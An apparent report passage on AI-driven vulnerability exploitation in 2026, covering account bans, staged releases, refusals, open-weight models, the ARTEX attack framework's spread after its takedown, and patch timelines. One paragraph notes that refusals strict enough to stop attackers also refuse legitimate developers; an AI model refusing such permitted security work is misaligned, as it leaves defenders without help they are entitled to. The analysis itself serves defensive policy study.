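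The evidence for 2026 better supports Chismon's judgement. Attackers exploited more flaws and did so sooner, and the backlog of fixes grew. The case for defenders depends more on what happens later, as developers work through the old flaws and use AI to check new code before releasing it.

### Keeping strong models from attackers

AI companies could help defenders by giving them better models than attackers have. They mainly use account bans, staged release and refusals.

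Banning an attacker's account interrupts the attack, but the AI company has to notice the misuse first, and the attacker may return under another name or buy access from an illegal reseller. Bans therefore work better against a particular operation than against a determined group.

In a staged release, a company first gives a model to selected defenders. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the larger patch releases from its partners suggest they used their early access well. The advantage lasts only until another company releases a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as good at finding flaws, was available to customers that spring.

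Refusals can slow down people who use an ordinary account, and half of the RAND participants with AI had at least one request refused. But a developer and an attacker may ask the same question about the same code, so a model strict enough to refuse the attacker can also refuse the developer. AI companies can partly solve this by checking who their customers are and giving approved security workers fewer restrictions, as OpenAI does. Large companies can probably pass such a check more easily than the volunteers who maintain a small open-source project.

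### Models and tools that nobody can recall

None of these limits works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026 by about June or July 2027.

Attack software is equally hard to withdraw. The developer of ARTEX, the framework behind many of the autumn's attacks, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Intezer found 8,427 internet addresses with an ARTEX console, the web page from which a user controls the framework, between June and 24 November. About 90 per cent first appeared after the removal.

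The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone published an English translation the day the original disappeared, and others made modified versions under new names. Defenders who block one version by name or address may therefore miss the next one.

The count overstates the number of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and consoles that moved to another address were counted again. Half of the consoles stayed online for no more than about eight days, so some users may only have been trying the software. The removal probably did not cause the growth, because news of the attacks and official warnings were drawing attention to ARTEX at the same time. The removal may have slowed the spread of ARTEX, but it clearly did not stop it.

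Limits on models can still make a framework like ARTEX less dangerous, because it is only as capable as the model it runs on. If attackers have to use an open-weight model, ARTEX will be several months behind what it could do with the best closed model.

### What six months can buy

A delay is useful only if defenders write and install fixes during it. Suppose half of all vulnerable servers belong to people who never update them, as Cisco Talos roughly estimated for PHP, and the other owners install the fix on half of their remaining servers each month. After one month, 75 per cent of all the servers are still vulnerable, and after six months, 51 per cent. A six-month delay therefore protects almost all the servers whose owners install updates, but none of the rest. Another six months would help the rest only if their owners used the time to replace the software or disconnect the machines.

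The time needed to write fixes also varies. PHP's developers took ten weeks to fix two difficult flaws, well within the gap that Epoch AI measured. But if maintainers kept patching at their May to November pace, they would fix about 590 of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog in six months, or 13 per cent. They could protect more people by starting with the flaws that are easiest to exploit in the most widely used programs.

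At the pace of the first ten days, developers would need about five months to fix all 948 Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI found. If an open-weight model could repeat the search six to seven months after OpenAI's, owners of Linux systems would have only a month or two to install the last fixes.
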